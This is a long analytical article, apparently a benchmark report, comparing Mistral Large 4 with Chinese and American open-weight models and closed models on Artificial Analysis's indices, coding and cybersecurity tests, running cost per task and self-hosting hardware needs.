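At least two other open models beat Large 4's coding score of 18.9, which might still have helped its ranking if the others had scored even lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 work out to a coding score of about 42. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 28% on FrontierCode, so it would need only about 5% on Terminal-Bench to match Large 4. It scored 31% there in the Coding Agent Index.

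Large 4 would still rank eighth if its Terminal-Bench score were the 41% that Mistral advertises instead of 25%. The benchmark has a weight of 10%, so the higher score would add 1.6 points, for a total of 27.6. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67% would add only 4.2 points, just enough to tie Large 4 with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ling 3.1 Flash.

GLM-5.3 is a useful comparison because the two models are almost equal on the Coding Agent Index but six points apart on the Intelligence Index. The known results set limits on how much of that gap three of the benchmarks could explain:

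| Benchmark | Weight | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Largest effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | At most 28% | About 15% | 2.0 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 40%, if it does as well as in the Coding Agent Index | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | At most 13% | At least 0% | 2.0 points |

DeepSeek's scores serve as the upper limits for GLM-5.3 on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. They were the highest of any open-weight model when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5. Together the three benchmarks could explain up to 5.5 of the six points, but reaching 5.5 would require GLM-5.3 to match DeepSeek on both benchmarks and Large 4 to fail every science task.

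The true figure is probably lower. GLM-5.3 scored 17.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Mistral's chart. If it scored about the same in Artificial Analysis's run, FrontierCode would explain less than half a point, and at least two of the six points would have to come from knowledge work, physics, factual questions and HLE-Diamond. So GLM-5.3 probably leads because it is somewhat better at several kinds of non-coding work, and perhaps also because it performs better with a minimal harness.

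Large 4 has one strong result outside coding. The preview scored 60% on AutomationBench-AA, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads all models with 78%. But the benchmark's weight is only 5%, so that result contributes three points.

### Twelve points behind the closed models, or 26

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, it reported that the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't public yet, scored 46.

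Artificial Analysis noted this wherever it gave the score, but it didn't follow its own definition. Its comparison page counts a model as open-weight if people can download the weights. Among models that met this definition on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 scored highest, with 32 points each. They trailed Claude Haiku 5.5, which had 36, and were 26 points behind Opus 5.5. According to Le Fil IA, that gap had been 12 points on the old index.

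The 26-point figure is the better one for 27 October, because a company choosing a model to run on its own hardware that day couldn't choose Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 12-point figure is more informative about how far Chinese laboratories were behind American ones, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already existed.

Once Kimi's weights were public on 4 November, the gap to Opus 5.5 was 12 points by either measure. Kimi's score didn't change, and it has remained well ahead of the other open models. Hy4 was second by 20 November, 11 points behind Kimi on the Intelligence Index. On 3 December Kimi was still first among open-weight models on the Progress Index, according to Raschka. Large 4 stayed at 26 throughout November, 20 points behind Kimi.

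### Did private tests expose overfitting?

There are two explanations for why open models lost ground in version 5. One, which Le Fil IA considers, is that models may have learned the older public tests, deliberately or not, and that private questions removed this advantage. Private tests and hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. A dozen open models lost 12 to 16 points while Opus 5.5 lost none, which fits this explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all models only on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public.

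The other explanation is that the new tasks are harder and closer to what the best closed models do well. Opus 5.5 leads on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, which together account for 40% of the index. On this view, open models were closer to closed models on the old index because its tasks were easier, not because it gave them an unfair advantage.

The results for individual benchmarks favour the second explanation. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps between open and closed models on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scores 37% to Opus 5.5's 68%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scores 34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Both benchmarks are public, but Terminal-Bench-Science is so new that few models can have trained on it, so it may work much like a private test for now. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of an older public exam, so open models should do well on it if they had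 memorised the older exam.

AA-Omniscience provides a more direct check for memorisation. For the new version, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions it had published and some that had become too easy. Scores fell by two points on average, with a median fall of 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the others. Widespread memorisation should have caused a larger fall, although the published questions may have been only a small part of the old test.

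CritPt shows how a harder test can widen a gap without any memorisation. The full set has 70 physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of those and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a difference of about 11 problems, or 27 percentage points. If both models also solved the 30 removed problems, the gap on the full set would be only 15 points.

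The strongest evidence comes from closed models at different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort grew from 10 points on version 4.3 to 20 on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it grew from 20 points to 29. Overfitting can't easily explain this growth, because a model has the same weights, and so has memorised the same answers, at every effort level. Long, careful work improves scores more on version 5 than it did on version 4.3, which widens the gap between strong and weak performers whether or not their weights are public.

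Harder tasks therefore probably explain most of the fall, and overfitting may explain some of it. To separate the two, Artificial Analysis could write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those in an old public benchmark, then see which models do worse on the new ones.

The reason matters to anyone choosing a model. If the older scores came from memorised answers, they exaggerated what open models could do. But if the new tasks are harder, the older scores may still be a good guide for easier work, and a business that doesn't need research-level physics has less reason to worry about a 26-point gap.

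Le Fil IA points out that the drawback of FrontierCode's secrecy now applies to most of the index. But anyone can download Large 4's weights and run the model on other tests to see whether the results are similar.

### The Cyber Index

Large 4 ranks higher on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which doesn't affect the Intelligence Index. The release scored 51%, third among the seven open-weight models in Mistral's chart, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). It scored 15 points higher than GLM-5.3, which beats it on general ability. The preview scored 50%, so the extra training changed little here too.

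The index combines three tests of defensive work, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained when the index launched in September. None of the tests requires a model to produce a working attack. In CWE-Bench-AA, a model searches a project for a vulnerability in a described area and repairs it. DeepsecBench-AA compares the vulnerabilities a model finds in application code with an expert-verified list. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, a model has to find, reproduce and patch memory errors in C and C++ programs.

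The preview's 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA greatly raised its overall score. If the three tests count equally, it averaged only 34% on the other two. Its index score therefore comes more from unusual skill with one kind of flaw, and from attempting tasks that several leading closed models refuse, than from consistent strength across security work.

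## How does it compare with Meta's open model?

Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open are almost level in general ability, scoring 26 and 25 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Large 4 is far ahead at command-line work, leading by 35 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Mistral's chart and by about 17 when both models run in what is very probably the same plain harness. Mistral's claim to lead Western open models by a wide margin therefore holds for some coding tests but not overall.

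### What Meta released

Muse Spark Open is the downloadable version of Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model that Meta launched in August 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, says the open version had extra safety training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a hosted service's safeguards, so Meta wanted the model itself to resist misuse.

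Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, presents the release as a change of direction for Meta, but the company still keeps its best models closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that it came soon after Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that Meta wants to keep proprietary. The scores for the closed models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*:

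| Meta model | Weights public? | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max effort) | No | 44 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max effort) | No | 37 |
| Muse Ember (max effort) | No | 36 |
| Muse Spark Open | Yes | 25 |

Muse Spark 1.3's score of 37 is very probably from version 5, because even the older Muse Spark Open scored 39 on version 4.3. The two models share a base model, so the 12-point gap between them must come from later training and perhaps a higher effort setting. Developers can train the open weights further with TorchTitan, Meta's training software, but they don't have Meta's data.

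Comparing Large 4 with Muse Spark Open shows little about which company builds better models, because Mistral published its flagship and Meta published a model it had already replaced. Meta's newer model, Muse Wonder, scores 18 points higher than Large 4.

Meta's licence is looser than Mistral's for small hosting companies. Le Fil IA reports that a firm reselling Muse Spark Open as a service needs an agreement with Meta only if its revenue exceeds $20 million. Any firm reselling Large 4 as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral.

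### Where Meta's model catches up

On 19 October, Muse Spark Open led the preview of Large 4 by 39 points to 38 on the old version of the index, although the preview won five of the ten tests. On version 5, Muse Spark Open and the preview tied at 25. The release of Large 4 scored 26 on that version, but it scores only 23 at medium effort.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the index, so a 35-point lead there would be worth 3.5 points. But Large 4 scores 25% in the index's own run of the benchmark, not 41%, and Muse Spark Open scores 8%. The actual lead is worth 1.7 points. AutomationBench-AA adds about half a point:

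| Part of the index | Weight | Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 25% | 8% | Large 4 gains 1.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 60% (preview) | 50% | Large 4 gains 0.5 |
| The other seven evaluations | 85% | – | – | Muse Spark Open gains about 1.2 |
| Whole index | 100% | 26 | 25 | Large 4 leads by 1 |

Meta's two scores in the table come from version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis kept both evaluations in version 5. The 1.2 points in the third row are what remains after subtracting the known results. Because the totals are rounded, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 2.2.

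Muse Spark Open would make up those 1.2 points if it scored about 1.4 points higher on average across the seven other evaluations. It could also make them up by leading by 12 points on HLE-Diamond, the test of expert-level questions, and tying on the rest. The totals aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

If Muse Spark Open matched Large 4's roughly 15% on FrontierCode 2.0, its score in the coding category would be about 12, compared with 18.9 for Large 4. Its average over knowledge work, science and general questions would then be about 29, compared with 28 for Large 4. The lower its FrontierCode score, the larger its lead outside coding would be. A high score would mean that part of Meta's recovery happens within coding.

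Meta's closed models may indicate where Muse Spark Open has an advantage. Muse Wonder scores highest of any model on GDP.pdf, which asks professional questions about long documents. Muse Ember has relatively little factual knowledge but rarely invents answers. It declines 64% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, and its hallucination rate is half that of Claude Haiku 5.5. If Muse Spark Open is similar, it probably gains on documents and on avoiding false answers. That is a guess, and each of these measures counts for only 5% of the index.

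### Did a poor set-up cause the 6%?

Meta describes Muse Spark Open as a model for coding and long agentic tasks, so its score of 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is surprisingly low. The score comes from the Coding Agent Index, where the model ran in an unnamed harness. Mistral labels the model "xhigh" in its chart of the whole index, and the 6% almost certainly comes from the same run.

The harness may have been Muse Code, Meta's own coding agent, because Artificial Analysis used it to test Muse Ember for the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis also tested Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex.

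The harness, whichever it was, probably didn't cause the low score. The model scored 8% in the Intelligence Index, which used a different set-up, and the difference between 6% and 8% is only about four of 198 attempts. A faulty connection between model and harness would be unlikely to affect both runs equally. Large 4, by contrast, scores 16 points higher in the Coding Agent Index than in the Intelligence Index, so about half of its 35-point lead depends on the set-up.

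The remaining 17-point lead is still clear, at 2.7 to 4.7 standard errors, depending on how much three attempts at the same task tend to agree.

Meta's extra safety training may have made Muse Spark Open refuse some tasks, which would count as failures. Refusals are harder to rule out than a bad harness, because a model keeps its safety training in every set-up. A Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for the closed Muse Spark 1.2 would help to show how much that training lowered the open model's score, if at all.

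Meta has since done much better on the Intelligence Index with Muse Ember, which scores 40.9%, 16 points more than Large 4. But Meta offers Ember only through its own API and Muse Code, so it isn't an option for anyone who needs to run a model on their own machines.

### Size, speed and running cost

The two models are similar in design, but Muse Spark Open is somewhat smaller, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Both can take in about a million tokens.

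Muse Spark Open accepts text, images, audio and video, while Large 4 accepts only text and images. Meta tested its model on video editing in DaVinci Resolve, an editing program, where it went through the footage frame by frame, picked the strongest moments and cropped them to a vertical format. Meta also had the model fix bugs and add features in an open-source iPhone app. Large 4 can't do the video editing without help from another model, but it is the more promising choice for server administration and other terminal work.

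Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. Each can have 512 GB of memory. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) puts the full-precision file at about 1.5 TB, so the model fits only if compressed. At one byte per parameter, it would need 816 GB and leave some room for the conversation. Large 4 would need about 1,050 GB at that precision, nearly all of the two machines' memory, so it would have to be compressed further.

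Apple's figures give a rough upper limit on speed. To produce each token, the computer must read the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 GB at one byte each. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 TB per second, which allows at most 29 tokens a second, or up to twice that if both machines read their share at the same time. At the lower speed, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens during a long task would need almost two hours, which is usable for one person but slow for a team.

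On identical hardware the models should produce tokens at similar speeds, with Meta's slightly faster because it has fewer active parameters. They differ more in how many tokens they use. The preview of Large 4 used 200 million tokens on the full Intelligence Index in October, and Muse Spark Open used 110 million, according to Le Fil IA. The released version of Large 4 has probably narrowed this gap, since it uses 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

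A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run if it uses more tokens. Maier gives Large 4's price as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosting companies that all charge $1.25 and $4.25 for Meta's model, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* gives the same prices for the closed version. Yet the October run cost $1,607 for Large 4, at Mistral's launch price, and $1,183 for Muse Spark Open.

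Whether Large 4 is cheaper than Meta's model depends mostly on whether Mistral's discount applies. With the discount, Large 4's bill would have fallen to about $804, well below Meta's. Maier's prices probably include the discount. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running cost the preview's biggest weakness, which was fair at the full price.

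### Is it the best open model from the West?

Nolan reported that Mistral called Large 4 the best open model built in the West when it released the model. That claim is milder than the one in Mistral's preview announcement, which used the phrase "significantly outperforming."

The size of the lead varies greatly between tests:

| Test | Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Beam 1.0 | Lead over the best of these rivals |
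|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Coding Agent Index | 41% | 6% | 3% | 35 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Intelligence Index | 25% | 8% | – | 17 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0, Mistral's chart | 19.7% | – | 2.9% | 17 points |
| Cyber Index | 51% | – | 34% | 17 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% (preview) | 50% | – | 10 points |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 26 | 25 | – | 1 point |

Large 4 convincingly beats Reflection AI's Beam 1.0 on all three tests they share. This isn't surprising, because Beam is much smaller, with fewer than half as many active parameters.

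Mistral includes Beam in its FrontierCode and Cyber Index charts but leaves out Muse Spark Open, perhaps because nobody had run Meta's model on those tests by then. Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark on which Mistral gives a score for Muse Spark Open, its closest American rival from October, and Meta's model does very badly on it. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Artificial Analysis's revised tests show weaknesses in Large 4's programming but support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity.

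There is little data for comparing Large 4 with open-weight models from the other large American companies. Mistral's coding charts include none from Google, OpenAI or Nvidia. Google's Gemma 4 31B appears only in a chart of Mistral's own test of harmful cybersecurity requests, which measures caution rather than ability. Gemma refused 84% of the requests and Large 4 refused 97%. None of the three companies has a model in the top eight on Artificial Analysis's list of 22 November, but that list also omits Meta, so it may not include their strongest models either.

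Mistral's claim may have been true of general ability on 29 October, when Large 4 was one point ahead of Muse Spark Open. It was no longer true by mid-November, because Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, was five points ahead of Large 4.

Large 4 could still be the best Western open-weight model for coding. It has a wide lead over Muse Spark Open and Beam on Terminal-Bench, but Mistral's charts don't include Inkling 2 Small. The question is open until someone publishes coding scores for Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small from the same set-up.

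In October, Downing reported that independent tests ranked the preview as the best AI model from outside the United States and China. This more modest description has held up better, since all seven open-weight models ahead of Large 4 in late November were from those two countries.

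## What does it cost to run compared with its rivals?

Mistral Large 4 costs an average of $2.06 per Intelligence Index task at high reasoning effort. For coding, it is probably much cheaper than GLM-5.3 because it uses about half as many tokens and each one costs less. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is even cheaper and scores higher on general ability, so Large 4 is better value only for some kinds of work.

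### How cheap tokens add up to an expensive task

An API bill is the number of tokens multiplied by their price, which differs for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. In agent work, most of the tokens are input the model has already read, because the harness resends the whole conversation after every command, with the new result at the end. Providers cache the earlier part and charge much less for it the next time.

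If each step of a task adds 4,000 tokens of new input, such as files and error messages, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply, the conversation is 300,000 tokens long after 60 steps. But the bill covers 9.15 million tokens, because each step sends the earlier conversation again, which adds 8.85 million.

Mistral's documentation lists the release at $0.70 per million tokens of new input, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.15, $0.003 and $0.60, all of which double at peak hours. Z.ai charges $1.40 for new input and $4.40 for output, with 81% off cached input, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. At those prices, the 60-step task would cost:

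| Model | Repeated input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.62 | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $0.05 | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2.35 | $0.34 | $0.26 | $2.95 |

Without a cache, the same task would cost $6.49 with Large 4. DeepSeek's output price is a little over half of Mistral's, but its cached price is less than a tenth of Mistral's. The gap in cached prices accounts for most of the difference between their totals.

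Real workloads also involve reading far more tokens than writing. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* reports that MiniMax-M4, a closed Chinese model from December 2026, read 13.9 billion tokens and wrote 143 million in its test run, or almost 100 tokens read for each one written.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June to capture all of this in one number. The current version divides the cost of each evaluation by its number of tasks, then averages the results using the index's weights. It uses API prices, so it excludes a company's own engineering and supervision costs.

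### The fall from $5.54 to $2.06

When Mistral published the weights on 29 October, the reported cost per Intelligence Index task was $5.54 for the preview and $2.06 for the release. That is a fall of 63%, and lower prices could explain most of it:

| Price per million tokens | Preview, list price | Preview, discounted | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.36 | $0.68 | $0.70 |
| Cached input | $0.14 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
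| Output | $4.18 | $2.09 | $2.10 |

Each of the release's prices is about half the preview's list price. If the release had used as many tokens as the preview, with the same share from the cache, it would have cost between $2.77 and $2.85. It actually cost $2.06, roughly a quarter less, so the rest of the saving must come from lower token use or more caching. This assumes that the preview's $5.54 was calculated at list prices and that both versions did the same tasks.

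Customers never saw a fall that large, because Mistral had already halved the list prices during the preview, according to its documentation. *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex, confirms that Mistral was selling the preview at the lower prices on 7 October. The average task would have cost a preview customer about $2.77 and now costs $2.06. The release's price list no longer shows a higher price beside the current one, so the discounted price seems to have become the normal price.

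Artificial Analysis now lists the preview at $4.21 per task, without explaining the change from $5.54. If $4.21 is based on list prices, halving those prices gives $2.11 to $2.17, and better efficiency saved no more than 5%. If it is based on the discounted prices, the price per token hardly changed and better efficiency must have halved the cost per task.

The time per task also fell by half, from 39.6 minutes to 20.0, but this could reflect faster servers as well as shorter answers, because Artificial Analysis calculates the time by dividing output tokens by output speed. Mistral reports 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The same reduction across the whole index would have cut the time to about 28 minutes, and the servers would have had to run almost 40% faster to bring it down to 20.

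The release is therefore more efficient than the preview, but how much more is uncertain. The $2.06 figure is more useful to a buyer because it is based on current prices and the downloadable weights.

### Is high effort worth the extra money?

On the Intelligence Index, high effort buys three points:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26 | $2.06 | 20.0 minutes |
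| Medium | 23 | $1.41 | 14.8 minutes |

Medium costs 32% less and takes 26% less time. Over 1,000 tasks it would save $650.

If software can check the results automatically, a team could run every task at medium and repeat only the failures at high. Each task then costs $1.41, plus $2.06 if the first attempt fails. This is cheaper than starting at high only if medium solves more than 68% of the tasks. On work as hard as the Intelligence Index, most first attempts would probably fail and the team would pay twice. On routine work, where medium nearly always succeeds, the team would save money. Mistral recommends medium for everyday tasks and high for those that need precision and thorough reasoning.

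Mistral charts both levels' scores on the Coding Agent Index but doesn't give the numbers. The three-point difference on the Intelligence Index may not apply to coding, which makes up only a quarter of that index.

### What the rivals cost

Artificial Analysis has published costs per task for several Chinese models, but on older versions of the index:

| Model | Cost per task | Version of the index |
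|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (high) | $2.06 | 5.0.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.68 | 4.1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | $0.26 | 4.3.2 |
| Kimi K3 | About $0.86 | An older version, August 2026 |

The DeepSeek figure is from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The Kimi K3 figure is from *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105*, published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

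Large 4's $2.06 is about eight times the $0.26 for DeepSeek's model, but part of that gap probably comes from the harder tasks in version 5, which would cost more on average with any model.

The old index allows a fairer estimate. Running Large 4's preview on it would have cost about $804 at the discounted prices, with $418 for 200 million output tokens and $386 for input. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 generated 210 million output tokens, which cost $252 at peak prices. If it used as many input tokens as the preview and cached the same share, its input cost at most $170, because DeepSeek charges 44% of Mistral's price for new input and a far smaller percentage for cached input. Its total would then be at most $422, about half of the preview's.

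Even if the release needs a quarter less than the preview, running the old index on it would cost around $600. DeepSeek's model is therefore almost certainly cheaper for general work, and it also scores seven points higher on version 5. Off-peak prices would halve DeepSeek's cost again.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro also reportedly costs less than Large 4 and scores higher, with 30 points to Large 4's 26. A cost per task from version 5 would show how much less it costs.

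### Token use in coding

On the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 used about 8.5 million tokens per task. Mistral says this is 47% fewer than GLM-5.3, which implies that GLM-5.3 used about 16 million. Some of the difference may come from the harness, which can change token use a great deal.

If both models read and write in the same proportions as in the 60-step example, Large 4 would cost about $0.85 per coding task and GLM-5.3 about $5.20 at Z.ai's own prices. The two are effectively tied on the index, so Large 4 is the better value for anyone buying from the makers.

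Other companies also host GLM-5.3, and some charge much less. In early October, *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 42 providers. InferenceNet charged only $0.05 for new input and $0.04 for cached input, but still $4.40 for output. At those prices, the average coding task would cost about $1.10 with GLM-5.3, only 30% more than with Large 4. But low prices can come with drawbacks. Reka, another cheaper host, offered a quarter of the full context window and produced just eight tokens per second.

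Large 4 may not get such competition soon. Mistral was its only seller at the preview, and the licence restricts other hosting companies.

DeepSeek's model is also cheaper than Large 4 for coding. In the 60-step example, it would have to use more than four and a half times as many tokens to cost the same, even at peak-hour prices. It appears on Mistral's chart, which ends at 20 million tokens per task, so it uses less than two and a half times Large 4's average.

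### Where Large 4 is the best value

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is the main competitor on value, because it is cheaper and often scores higher:

| Test | Large 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 26 | 33 | DeepSeek |
| FrontierCode 2.0, run by Artificial Analysis | About 15% | 28% | DeepSeek |
| Cyber Index | 51% | 57% | DeepSeek |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Coding Agent Index | 41% | 31% | Large 4, if failures are expensive |

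On Terminal-Bench, Large 4 solves ten more tasks out of every 100 than DeepSeek's model. At the index average of $0.85 per task, running all 100 would cost $85. Even if DeepSeek's model were free, each additional solved task would cost about $8.50, far less than an hour of a programmer's time. Terminal tasks may use more tokens than the index average, but Large 4 would still be worth it for many companies at triple the cost.

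That conclusion depends on a 10-point lead that may be due to chance and was measured with the harness in which Large 4 does best. A team that uses a plainer harness should test both models before paying more for Large 4. A team that can easily check results and tolerate failures should probably choose DeepSeek's model, which costs less per solved task even on Terminal-Bench.

Large 4 is also a reasonable choice for finding and patching memory errors in C and C++ programs, where the preview had the highest score of any model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken it on Terminal-Bench by a wide margin, so Large 4 compares best there with the models that people could download on 29 October.

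### Hosting the weights

A company that runs Large 4 on its own hardware pays for machines, electricity and staff instead of paying by the token, and it has these costs even when no one is using the model. The machines must have enough memory for all 1.05 trillion parameters.

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights |
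|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2,100 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1,050 GB |
| 4-bit | About 0.55 | About 580 GB |

Four bits are half a byte, but compressed models also store scaling factors and usually keep some layers at higher precision. The figure of 0.55 bytes per parameter comes from a DeepSeek model that, according to the programmer Willison (2026), has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 GB.

According to KIberblick, the compressed version requires four GB300 GPUs, which have 288 GB of memory each, or 1,152 GB in total. At 4-bit precision, the model's weights leave about 570 GB of that for other uses, mainly the KV cache, which stores the model's notes on each conversation. The cache's size per token depends on the model's design. If it were 50 KB, a conversation of 300,000 tokens would need 15 GB, and the machine could hold at most 38 such conversations at once.

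IntuitionLabs reports that Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, can run on a single eight-GPU server when compressed to 4 bits. An older server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of memory, so Large 4 would leave only 60 GB for conversations, enough for four of that length.

Whether hosting saves money depends mostly on how busy the machines are. If the four GPUs rent for $6 an hour each, the company pays $24 an hour, which would buy nearly 12 tasks from Mistral at $2.06 each. A task takes about 20 minutes, so the company would need to keep about four running at all times to break even. If its staff use the model for only 40 hours a week, it would need about 16 running at once. That is realistic for a large engineering department but not for a small team, and the break-even estimate leaves out the cost of the people who maintain the system.

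DeepSeek's model is easier to host as well. Its 552 billion parameters would take up about 300 GB at the same precision, so two of the four GPUs would be enough. It also has far fewer active parameters, so the same hardware could serve more people.
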